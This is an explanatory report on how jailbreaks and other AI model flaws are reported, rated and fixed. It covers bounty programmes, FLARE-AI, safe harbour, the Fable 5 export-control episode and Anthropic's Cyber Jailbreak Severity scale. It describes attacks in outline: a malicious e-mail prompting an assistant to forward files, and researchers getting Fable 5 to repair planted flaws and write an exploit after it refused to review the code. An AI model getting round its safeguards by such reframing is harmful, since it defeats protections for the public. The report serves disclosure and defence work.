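The note overstates its case in places, such as when it says that such classifiers can "always be fooled". Randomised smoothing can guarantee that no sufficiently small change will alter a particular answer. But the note's advice is still sound. CERT/CC warned that cleaning up the input or hiding the gradient fails against an attacker who knows about the defence, and most of the defences that researchers examined in 2018 and 2020 failed in this way.

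### Is a bad answer a vulnerability?

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring and Householder, 2021) uses this definition in a thought experiment about what would have to change if flaws in machine-learning models received CVE IDs. The definition is broad enough to include many jailbreaks. The CVE catalogue's definition is narrower because it requires a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability.

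Developers also expect models to make mistakes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, use the example of a spam filter. A report that one unwanted message got through is almost useless. Even thousands of missed messages may only lead to another round of training, but a report that describes an easy way to get any message through is valuable. Some outputs are so bad that a single case is enough to make a report valuable.

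Between these extremes, each side can mislead the other. A finder can make an accurate moderation system look biased by collecting a few dozen of its unfair decisions. A company can dismiss a valid report by saying the errors are within the normal range, which outsiders can't check without the company's data.

The people who run the CVE system disagree about which cases deserve an ID. When the program's AI working group surveyed members on the question, it got "surprisingly mixed results", according to minutes from January 2025 (CVE Program, 2025). The group has since drafted a playbook, and other CVE Program minutes report its view that most problems arise in the applications built on models rather than in the models themselves.

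This distinction works well for some prompt injections. If a malicious e-mail can make an assistant forward private files, the attack clearly breaches confidentiality, and the company can stop the assistant from sending files without the user's approval. The standard list of software weaknesses already includes an entry for prompt injection, and CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, lists 32 vulnerabilities that refer to it. The distinction is less helpful for a jailbreak, where the answer itself is harmful.

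OpenAI (2025) now assigns CVE IDs for its own products, under a policy for technical security vulnerabilities that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems and data. Researchers increasingly use the broader word "flaw" for other problems. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include anything that allows a violation of a safety or security policy, with or without an attacker. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, so a developer could avoid some reports by stating the scope narrowly.

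### Reproducing a flaw that comes and goes

A software bug usually appears every time someone repeats the right steps, but a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time because it normally picks its words partly at random. If a jailbreak works once in 20 tries on average, a developer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of never seeing it work, and could reject a valid report in good faith. The developer would need 59 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

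Checking a repair takes even more work. To be 95% sure that the attack's success rate is now below 1%, the developer needs to see it fail 299 times in a row. These figures assume that every try is independent and that the attacker keeps using the same prompt.

The finder and the developer may be testing different systems. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and how and from where the finder accessed it, since one model may run on a website, through a programming interface and inside another company's product. Most reporting forms identify the model only by name. Users often can't see the version, and once the company has changed the model, nobody outside it can repeat the original test.

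Reports of model flaws therefore need a success rate and a number of tries as well as an example. Even with ordinary software, it can be hard to agree on whether a flaw is fixed. Project Zero often debated this with vendors, and its deadlines no longer depend on the answer.

### One attack, several companies

An attack that works on one model can also work on others, as Szegedy and colleagues found with image models in 2013 and Zou and colleagues found with chatbots in 2023. A single attack may therefore work on the products of five competing companies. According to Longpre and colleagues, a company that receives a report doesn't normally pass it on to the others, so the finder has to contact each company separately and fill in a different form each time.

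Different software products can also share a flaw, and a coordinator usually handles its disclosure. CERT/CC already tells downstream vendors about flaws in the components they use. It has agreed to take reports from FLARE-AI, a system that can send one report to several recipients. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts will review these reports and arrange disclosure with the affected developers when warranted.

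When a flaw is in a shared software component, the coordinator usually knows who uses the component or can ask its maker. But no one keeps a list of the models that a given jailbreak works on, so the finder or the coordinator has to test them one by one. A new model may also turn out to be vulnerable after the embargo has ended.

It also becomes harder to decide when the embargo should end. If one company blocks the attack within a week and another needs three months, an early date exposes the slower company's users, while a late one keeps everyone else uninformed for longer. Each extra company that receives the details also raises the risk of a leak.

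### Can a developer patch a jailbreak?

In ordinary software, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines and replace them, but a neural network has no such lines. Cattell and colleagues write that fixing a flaw in a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. Google similarly argues that stopping models from producing forbidden content needs long-term work. Longpre and colleagues note that Google's reward programme for AI vulnerabilities excludes these problems and directs them to separate channels.

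Other researchers reply that the developer doesn't have to repair the model itself. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a defender could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. A language model wrote many variations on each example, and the defender used them to update a safeguard. The best of five methods fine-tuned a classifier that screens user prompts.

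Given one example of each jailbreak strategy, this method cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on further jailbreaks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 on jailbreaks that differed more from the examples. An attack that originally worked half the time would now work about 0.2% of the time in the first case and 3.3% in the second.

The factor of 15 is the better guide to real use because attackers change methods once the old ones stop working. Even at a success rate of 3.3%, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. The experiment also measured only how well a filter learns known strategies, so it doesn't show how soon a determined person would find a new one.

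A quick repair can still make attacks much less successful. In the previous section's example, an attacker needed 3 days to find a new attack after each change and the defender needed 10 days to respond, so attacks succeeded 72% of the time on average. If the defender responded in one day, the average would fall to 30%. But the response time starts when the attack does, and a classifier can't learn from an example that nobody has noticed or reported.

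Later experience supports both sides. Anthropic had reportedly fixed the jailbreak that led to the restrictions on Claude Fable 5 by mid-July 2026. But it replaced its two original classifiers with the exchange classifier to catch requests split into harmless-looking fragments. More training examples might not have been enough, because each original classifier covered only part of the exchange.

Google is right that a filter leaves the underlying weakness in place. But when setting an embargo, it matters more whether the company can block the reported attack and close variants of it within days, and the evidence suggests that it often can. Software vendors do something similar when they switch off a vulnerable feature while they work on a proper fix. A hosted model has an advantage here, because the company can update every user at once and attackers get no patch to study.

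### Weights that nobody can recall

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using the old version. The developer can publish a better one, but people who want to exploit the flaw have no reason to switch. An embargo normally gives a fix time to reach users, but in this case it only delays when defenders and attackers learn the details.

Some hardware is almost as hard to fix as an open model. CERT/CC's guide describes household devices that need new firmware or physical replacement, which happens slowly if at all. Project Zero made exceptions to its deadline for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. But the owner of a faulty device normally wants it repaired, whereas the person running an open model may be the attacker. Someone who finds a flaw in an open model has to decide how much detail to publish at all, and waiting longer does little to make that decision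 easier.

### Two redesigns

Cattell and colleagues propose a parallel system, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, with its own catalogue of flaws. It would make four main changes:

- Developers would extend their model cards, the documents that describe a model, to state in detail what it is for and what it is not for. Reviewers would judge each report against that statement.
- The scope could grow to include common uses that the developer had not foreseen.
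- An independent panel would settle disputes between finders and developers.
- An automated process would help to check and reproduce reports.

Suppose a company says its chatbot is for drafting letters, but many people use it for medical advice. Under a fixed scope, the company could dismiss a report about dangerous dosages on the grounds that the chatbot was being misused. Under the proposal, medical advice could become part of the scope, and the panel could decide whether the report was valid. The panel also helps with the statistical disputes, because neither side judges its own evidence.

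Cattell and colleagues describe JPEG compression as a simple way to defeat adversarial examples, but attackers can get around it once they know about it. An automated check that only reran the finder's original example would accept compression as a repair and close the report, which is the same mistake as in a static evaluation.

The proposal has had little practical testing. One of its designers acknowledges on AI Village's page *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that the paper doesn't discuss drawbacks, mostly because nobody had tried the process. AI Village was testing parts of it at its second Generative Red Team, an event where members of the public attack models. The system would also need developers to write honest scope statements and accept the panel's decisions.

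Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, took a much smaller step in August 2026 with its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. The policy covers only flaws that Transluce's own staff find, so it needs nobody else's agreement. It separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws.

A problem counts as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, is widely seen as undesirable, gives malicious people meaningful help towards near-term harm, and has a specific, feasible fix. Ordinary software flaws usually qualify, and so do universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to a longer period because the developer is making a real effort. It may also warn other developers whose models could have the same flaw.

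Behavioural flaws include flattery, manipulation, hate speech and harm to users' mental health. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to apply it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, for example, a 60-day embargo would mostly protect the company, because publication gives attackers little help and may lead people to choose a safer product.

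This is a sensible reason to treat the two groups differently, but the requirement for a fix is hard to apply to jailbreaks. If Google is right that jailbreaks need long-term work, a universal jailbreak may have no specific fix. It would then fail Transluce's test, even though the policy lists it as an example of a security vulnerability. A jailbreak of an open model fits the requirement even less well, because nobody can patch the copies already in use.

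Transluce makes an exception for the most dangerous of these cases and may withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, such as instructions for making weapons, especially when no one can patch the system. The finder still has to judge how dangerous the information is, and Transluce has no outside panel to review that judgement.

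## Where can a researcher report a model flaw, and what happens then?

Transluce wrote a disclosure policy for its own staff, but an independent researcher who finds a jailbreak must first work out who accepts such reports. Several large developers exclude jailbreaks from their bug bounties, and developers that do pay for them usually require secrecy in return.

### Twelve reporting systems

Longpre and colleagues compared twelve existing reporting systems before building their own, FLARE-AI. Four belonged to AI developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google). The rest came from public incident databases, security coordinators such as CERT/CC, and similar bodies.

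Only three of the twelve let people report anonymously. Nine offered a way to make the problem public, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations. The forms ranged in length from 7 fields, in OpenAI's form for security flaws, to 53, in the form from the research organisation MITRE.

The figure of nine is less encouraging for jailbreaks, because the developers' forms that allowed publication were those for security vulnerabilities, and the twelve did not include Anthropic's invitation-only jailbreak programme, which forbids publication. Even developers with a process for coordination don't normally use it to warn competitors. Longpre and colleagues checked the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so the survey misses several later changes.

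They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in mid-2025, including nine people at AI developers and 14 academics. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic took reports, and even fewer had heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. Recipients also wanted to know whether the finder had gone public or was about to, because that affects how urgent a case is, but only CERT/CC and Google had a field for it.

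### One report, many recipients

A report goes through FLARE-AI in five steps:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
2. The first two answers determine which questions follow. A jailbreak that nobody has misused yet would count as a vulnerability, for example, while a chatbot that harmed a patient with bad advice would count as a real-world incident.
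3. The reporter fills in six required fields and as many of the optional ones as they can, up to 30 in all.
4. The software turns the answers into a file with standard labels, which other organisations' programs can read.
5. The software suggests recipients. If the report names a model, the list includes its developer and any relevant coordinators and incident databases. The reporter chooses among them, and the software sends the report by e-mail or directly into the recipients' own systems.

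If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the process stops at the first step and the reporter is told which specialist authorities to contact. Possessing such material, or sending it as evidence, can be a crime. Only one of the twelve existing systems gave any guidance on this.

Reporters can also download the file and send it themselves. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

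Reporting a flaw to five companies through FLARE-AI takes hardly more work than reporting it to one, but each company still decides whether to act. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or quicker fixes. They expect large companies to connect their systems to it more easily than small companies will.

### What the developers accept

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) is the source for the rules at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and for the terms of Anthropic's cyber programme. The other entries in the table come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own pages and from press reports.

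| Programme | Are jailbreaks in scope? | Top reward | Terms or other route |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | No | $172,000 with bonuses | Confidential until a fix, then publication at an agreed time |
| OpenAI safety bounty | No, but prompt injection is | $7,500 | Security bounty's rules, with additions |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal ones | $50,000 | By application; secrecy agreement |
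| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal biological ones | $35,000 | By application; secrecy agreement covers even fixed jailbreaks |
| Anthropic cyber programme for Claude Fable 5 | Cyber ones | None | Open to anyone; publication at an agreed time |
| Google | No | None for jailbreaks | Feedback buttons in the product |
| Meta | No | None for jailbreaks | None named |
| SpaceXAI | No | None for jailbreaks | Safety e-mail address |

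The largest reward is for ordinary software flaws. In *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that OpenAI increased its security bounties in November 2026. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Pogorelec describes the programme as paying for vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software and does not mention it being extended to model behaviour, for which OpenAI has separate programmes.

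OpenAI (2026) opened its safety bounty in March. It covers prompt injection against agents if the attack works at least half the time. The journalist Tom Quinn gives the top reward as $7,500, and SecurityWeek reports that the program follows the security bounty's rules, with several additions. The 50% threshold keeps OpenAI's staff from spending time on flukes, but it also excludes some dangerous attacks. If an injection works 30% of the time and an attacker puts it in ten e-mails, there is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds, assuming the attempts are independent.

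OpenAI leaves jailbreaks out of this programme. It may pay for other flaws that lead directly to harm, but only if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It used similar reasoning when it launched its first bounty in 2023. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, the company said that model safety issues were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

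A bounty programme can still cover jailbreaks if the company defines success in advance, as OpenAI did for biology. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer all five test questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward.

Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* receive a private set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of the latest model with its classifiers in place. Anthropic bases the reward on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

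Anthropic accepts some reports of weapons-related jailbreaks from researchers outside these bounties, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that such researchers have nowhere safe to send them. In a May 2025 update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic began accepting reports of universal biological jailbreaks that people had seen on public forums. By January 2026, its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* also had a form for those that people had identified themselves. Coordinated disclosure also requires a reply, a deadline and rules about publication, which a form alone does not provide.

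They base their criticism of Google and SpaceXAI on having tried the companies' reporting channels. In Google's products, users can mark an answer as unsafe but get no acknowledgement. Users can also file a legal complaint about an answer, on a form with a warning that Google may take no action. Neither route has a place to describe the jailbreak. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

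One unanswered e-mail doesn't show how SpaceXAI treats reports in general. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore reports for fear of being sued, because a record that they knew about a danger could later help someone prove negligence. They cite legal scholars who have warned of this incentive since 2024, but have no direct evidence that it influenced any particular company. Reports could also go unanswered because a safety team is overworked.

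### Secrecy and self-grading

Participants in Anthropic's model safety bounty may say that the programme exists and that they take part, but they need the company's consent to reveal any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement for the GPT-5.5 bounty covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that such agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public. Governments and users can't learn how often testers succeed or how quickly companies respond. It is also unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company may then warn another. Rather than sign, some researchers post their jailbreaks on social media, where attackers can use them before any company has a fix.

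Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for governments and for developers, including OpenAI. Both critics know the reporting channels at first hand, but the pay, credit and freedom to publish that they propose would also benefit people like them.

Developers defend secrecy mainly with the usual argument for an embargo, that early publication helps attackers. OpenAI relies on this argument for security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept it, but it justifies only a temporary embargo. Anthropic sets a deadline when it reports flaws in other people's software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened that deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

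There are good reasons to keep some details secret for longer. A fix may block the reported prompt but not every variation, and the same method may still work on another company's model. Leaked test questions would also no longer give a company a fair test. These reasons justify withholding a working prompt, but not preventing the researcher who found it from warning the other company.

The two sides disagree less than the essay's title suggests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let companies keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. They want researchers to be able to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and to tell governments and other affected developers about the flaw.

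Anthropic already gives researchers more freedom outside biology. It supports their right to publish ordinary security flaws and asks only to coordinate the timing. It also promises never to restrict them from reporting similar flaws in other companies' services. The rules are much the same for the Fable 5 cyber programme, which Anthropic launched after the US government restricted the model over a cyber jailbreak.

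Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that the cyber channel is open and the biology one is closed because of political pressure. They may be right, but the subjects also differ. Defenders can use a newly revealed software flaw to repair their systems, while a recipe for a pathogen helps them much less.

OpenAI and Anthropic each decide whether a submission to their own programme counts as a success, and Anthropic uses a rubric that outsiders can't see. A company that advertises how well its safeguards work has a reason to rate a break as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. If management overruled the expert, the company would have to count the case in its published statistics.

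Their evidence that companies do underrate the severity of flaws comes mostly from experience. Gleave reports that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are. Such disputes can also arise when the tester overrates a finding, and the secrecy agreements prevent anyone else from checking who was right.

### Legal risk and safe harbour

A researcher who tests a model without joining a programme can get into legal trouble. Asking a chatbot for forbidden material usually breaks the company's terms of use. The company can close the researcher's account and might also sue for breach of contract.

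In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer without authorisation. A company could argue that someone who breaks its terms has no authorisation. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this does not prevent private lawsuits. It is also unclear whether the policy covers tests for biased or hateful answers, which may not count as security research.

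Researchers also worry about copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and security researchers already have one. AI researchers asked for an exemption to test generative models for bias and other harmful behaviour, but the Librarian refused in October 2024 on the advice of the Copyright Office.

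The Copyright Office concluded that the obstacles the researchers described, such as closed accounts, came from the companies' control over their platforms and not from section 1201, so an exemption would not have removed them. It did not find that jailbreaking breaks copyright law.

That reasoning makes the companies largely responsible for the remedy. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), a group led by Longpre asked developers to make a legal promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts for that testing. The technical promise matters because monitoring software can't easily distinguish researchers from attackers, and losing an account can end a project even without a lawsuit.

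*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a second paper by a larger group, added proposals for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a central body to coordinate reports that affect several developers. FLARE-AI provides the standard report and part of the coordination.

Companies have only partly adopted safe harbour. By July 2024, OpenAI had promised it for research on model behaviour that followed the company's policy, but its security bounty programme did not accept or pay for reports about model behaviour. The bounty platform HackerOne now records an "AI safe harbour" separately from its standard one. Its entry for Anthropic's former disclosure programme marks the standard field "true" and leaves the AI field empty. Anthropic may have declined the AI version, or nobody may have filled in the field.

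A company can also make promises only about its own actions. It can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or make it legal to possess illegal images. In 2026 Longpre and colleagues still called safe harbour essential and the questions about researchers' liability difficult.

### Sharing with competitors and governments

A researcher would need to report a jailbreak only once if companies reliably warned each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement to share such warnings among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to one member usually reaches the others.

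AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testing groups, sets minimum conditions of access, independence and transparency for evaluations that a developer has agreed to. It can help an organisation such as FAR.AI negotiate a contract, but it doesn't give a researcher without such an agreement anywhere to report a jailbreak.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must report them to national authorities. The act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

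A jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone has misused it would not normally meet this definition. Companies must therefore tell regulators about many of the worst failures after they happen, but the law doesn't require them to pass on most early warnings. FLARE-AI's reports are not in the format that the AI Office or other regulators need, though some of its recipients can forward cases to the authorities.

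### One jailbreak, three companies

Suppose an independent researcher finds a technique that gets detailed answers about biological weapons from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The researcher could earn up to $85,000 from the two bounties combined, but would have to apply to both, sign both agreements and show that the technique works on each company's own questions. After submitting the technique to Anthropic, they may need Anthropic's consent to tell OpenAI. If consent takes 20 days and OpenAI then needs 10 days to block the technique, OpenAI's model stays vulnerable for 30 days instead of 10. Google offers no bounty for the finding, so the researcher can only flag individual answers or look for a personal contact.

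The researcher can avoid the secrecy agreements by giving up the money and using Anthropic's public form, OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content and Google's feedback button. But the three companies would have no common deadline, and nobody would check that all of them had fixed the problem. Suppose each report has an independent 60% chance of leading to a fix. All three companies would fix the flaw only 22% of the time (0.6³), and in the other 78% of cases an attacker could still exploit it in at least one model.

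The researcher could use FLARE-AI to send one report to the companies and to CERT/CC. CERT/CC could coordinate the case but can't make a company respond.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a central clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, with additional powers to grade and reward reports. The case would then go as follows:

1. The researcher proves their identity and submits the jailbreak once.
2. The clearinghouse grades it against a rubric that all the developers helped to write, and outside specialists check whether the dangerous answers are correct.
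3. It notifies the three companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a single limited embargo.
4. It helps the companies to share fixes, for example by hosting examples on which they can train their classifiers.
5. When the embargo ends, the researcher can publish a general account under their own name and collect a reward from money the companies have contributed. The clearinghouse publishes statistics on how long each company takes to fix such flaws.

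If this raised each company's chance of fixing the flaw to 90%, all three would fix it 73% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has run such a clearinghouse for jailbreaks.

CERT/CC can publish the details of an ordinary software flaw if a company is slow to fix it, but the proposed clearinghouse could not safely publish a working method for getting weapons instructions. It would have to put pressure on the company by publicising the delay, which could be awkward if that company helped pay for the rewards. Identity checks would also deter people who will only report anonymously.

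A clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for models that are still vulnerable, and one break-in could expose them all. FLARE-AI reduces that danger by not storing reports, but the reporter and the recipients then have to follow up on each case themselves.

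## How should the severity of a reported jailbreak be judged?

Whoever receives a jailbreak report has to decide how dangerous the jailbreak is, because a minor one can wait for the next update, while a serious one may justify taking a model offline. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to the model for 19 days. The two sides had no common scale for comparing their views, and Anthropic has since drafted one.

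### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Within days, US officials heard that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter in a call with the White House. CNAS writes that officials heard similar reports from several other companies, and that they acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

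On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the two models. The government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

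### What Amazon's researchers found

The government said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". It was concerned that the jailbreak gave attackers information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic described the problem as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had seen only "verbal evidence". Anthropic presumably meant evidence from the government, because it already had a copy of Amazon's paper.

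Anthropic had privately shown that paper to Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who runs Luta Security. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. According to her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when they asked for that instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

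Moussouris saw this as ordinary defensive work, since programmers constantly need to find flaws, fix them and check the fixes. Kahn adds that a model has to find a flaw to fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to find flaws.

Anthropic reports that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. This may be the same code that the milder account describes as a script for testing a repair, because testing a security fix often requires attempting the attack it should stop.

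Anthropic then tested other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All the tested models, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

By 15 June about 100 security professionals had made a similar argument in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief. They wrote that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that withdrawing them would hurt defenders while Chinese models kept improving.

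The letter is weak evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the paper when they signed. She had read it, but Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer. Anthropic ran the comparison with other models while its product was banned. Outsiders cannot properly check any of these accounts, because Amazon's paper, the government's analysis and the details of Anthropic's tests remain unpublished. As of mid-June, it was unclear why Amazon had tested Fable 5 and when it had first contacted Anthropic.

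The public accounts support Anthropic's main claim that the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but they do not show that Fable 5's safeguards worked as intended.

### The safety margin and the repair

Fable 5's safeguard classifiers for cybersecurity have to separate attackers from defenders who ask for much the same things. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

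- Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders. Writing ransomware and sabotaging a power grid are examples, and the classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual uses include developing exploits and breaking into networks. Security professionals do this work with permission, but Fable 5 blocks it until Anthropic has a better way to confirm who is asking.
- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Fable 5 allows many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
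- Benign uses include debugging and installing patches. The classifiers should let these through but sometimes block them by mistake.

No classifier can separate the categories perfectly, so Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. In a hypothetical case where 100 out of a million requests are harmful, one setting might catch 95 of them and also block 1,000 harmless requests, while a stricter one might catch 99 and block 10,000. The stricter setting stops four more harmful requests but also blocks 9,000 more harmless ones. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than it gave any earlier model.

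The margin also affects how much a jailbreak matters. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it lets through a request that the classifiers would have blocked only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor.

Amazon's case only partly fits that label. Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk use that Fable 5 should block, and the model wrote a working demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic calls the case borderline and the work routine. Both descriptions can be true if a safeguard missed something it was meant to catch and the mistake did little damage.

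Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would need 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Anthropic adds that the answers that do get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, not variations of it. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

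Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, but she was right about the effect on defenders, because the new classifier also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how many more.

When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, which reduces the harm to ordinary users. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit, so a user whose request is blocked may still get similar help. This fallback makes sense only if the original jailbreak was not very dangerous.

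### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating such cases, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for findings that are merely informational up to CJS-4 for critical ones. Each level should be several times as serious as the one below. An evaluator scores the jailbreak on four axes:

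1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if an expert has to pick out a few useful answers from many useless ones.
2. Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
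3. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, scores 0.

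The evaluator adds the four scores to get a provisional level, unless capability gain is 0. In that case, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Evaluators may then raise the level but never lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous on its own, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. They might also raise it because nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or because it is more dangerous when combined with another known problem.

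A simple sum needs a correction like this because it counts a point on any axis equally. Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and 0 on the other two axes, while another scores 1, 1, 2 and 2. Both total 6, although the first could help experts do severe damage and the second adds little to what attackers already have. An evaluator can raise the first score but cannot lower the second, so the rule errs on the side of caution. It also prevents a company from arguing a high total down afterward, though the company could still give low scores on the individual axes.

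### Log4Shell and Fable 5 on the scale

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If an attacker had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw, when no other tool could, they would have gained a way into many systems whose owners did not know they were vulnerable. The jailbreak would therefore count as severe.

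If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same output, the capability gain and the CJS level are both 0, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. Scoring it 0 does not break the rule against lowering a score, because that rule limits how an evaluator may adjust a single assessment, and this is a new assessment made when attackers have better tools.

The same method gives a rough assessment of the Fable 5 jailbreak. Amazon's technique worked on several flaws, so it would score above 0 for breadth. The manual steps would lower its score for ease of weaponisation. Its discoverability score would be high because the press described the technique within days. These three scores would count in full if an evaluator gave capability gain a 1, but they would not matter if it were 0, as Anthropic's tests suggest.

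In June, the two sides disagreed largely about that one score. According to the open letter, the government justified the controls by claiming that Fable 5 gave attackers an advantage that other models did not. Anthropic and the letter's signatories denied this. A shared scale would have made the disagreement clearer, but settling it would still have required testing the models.

### Rival scales

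CNAS proposed four axes of its own on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. They overlap with Anthropic's but were designed for government officials and cover more than cybersecurity.

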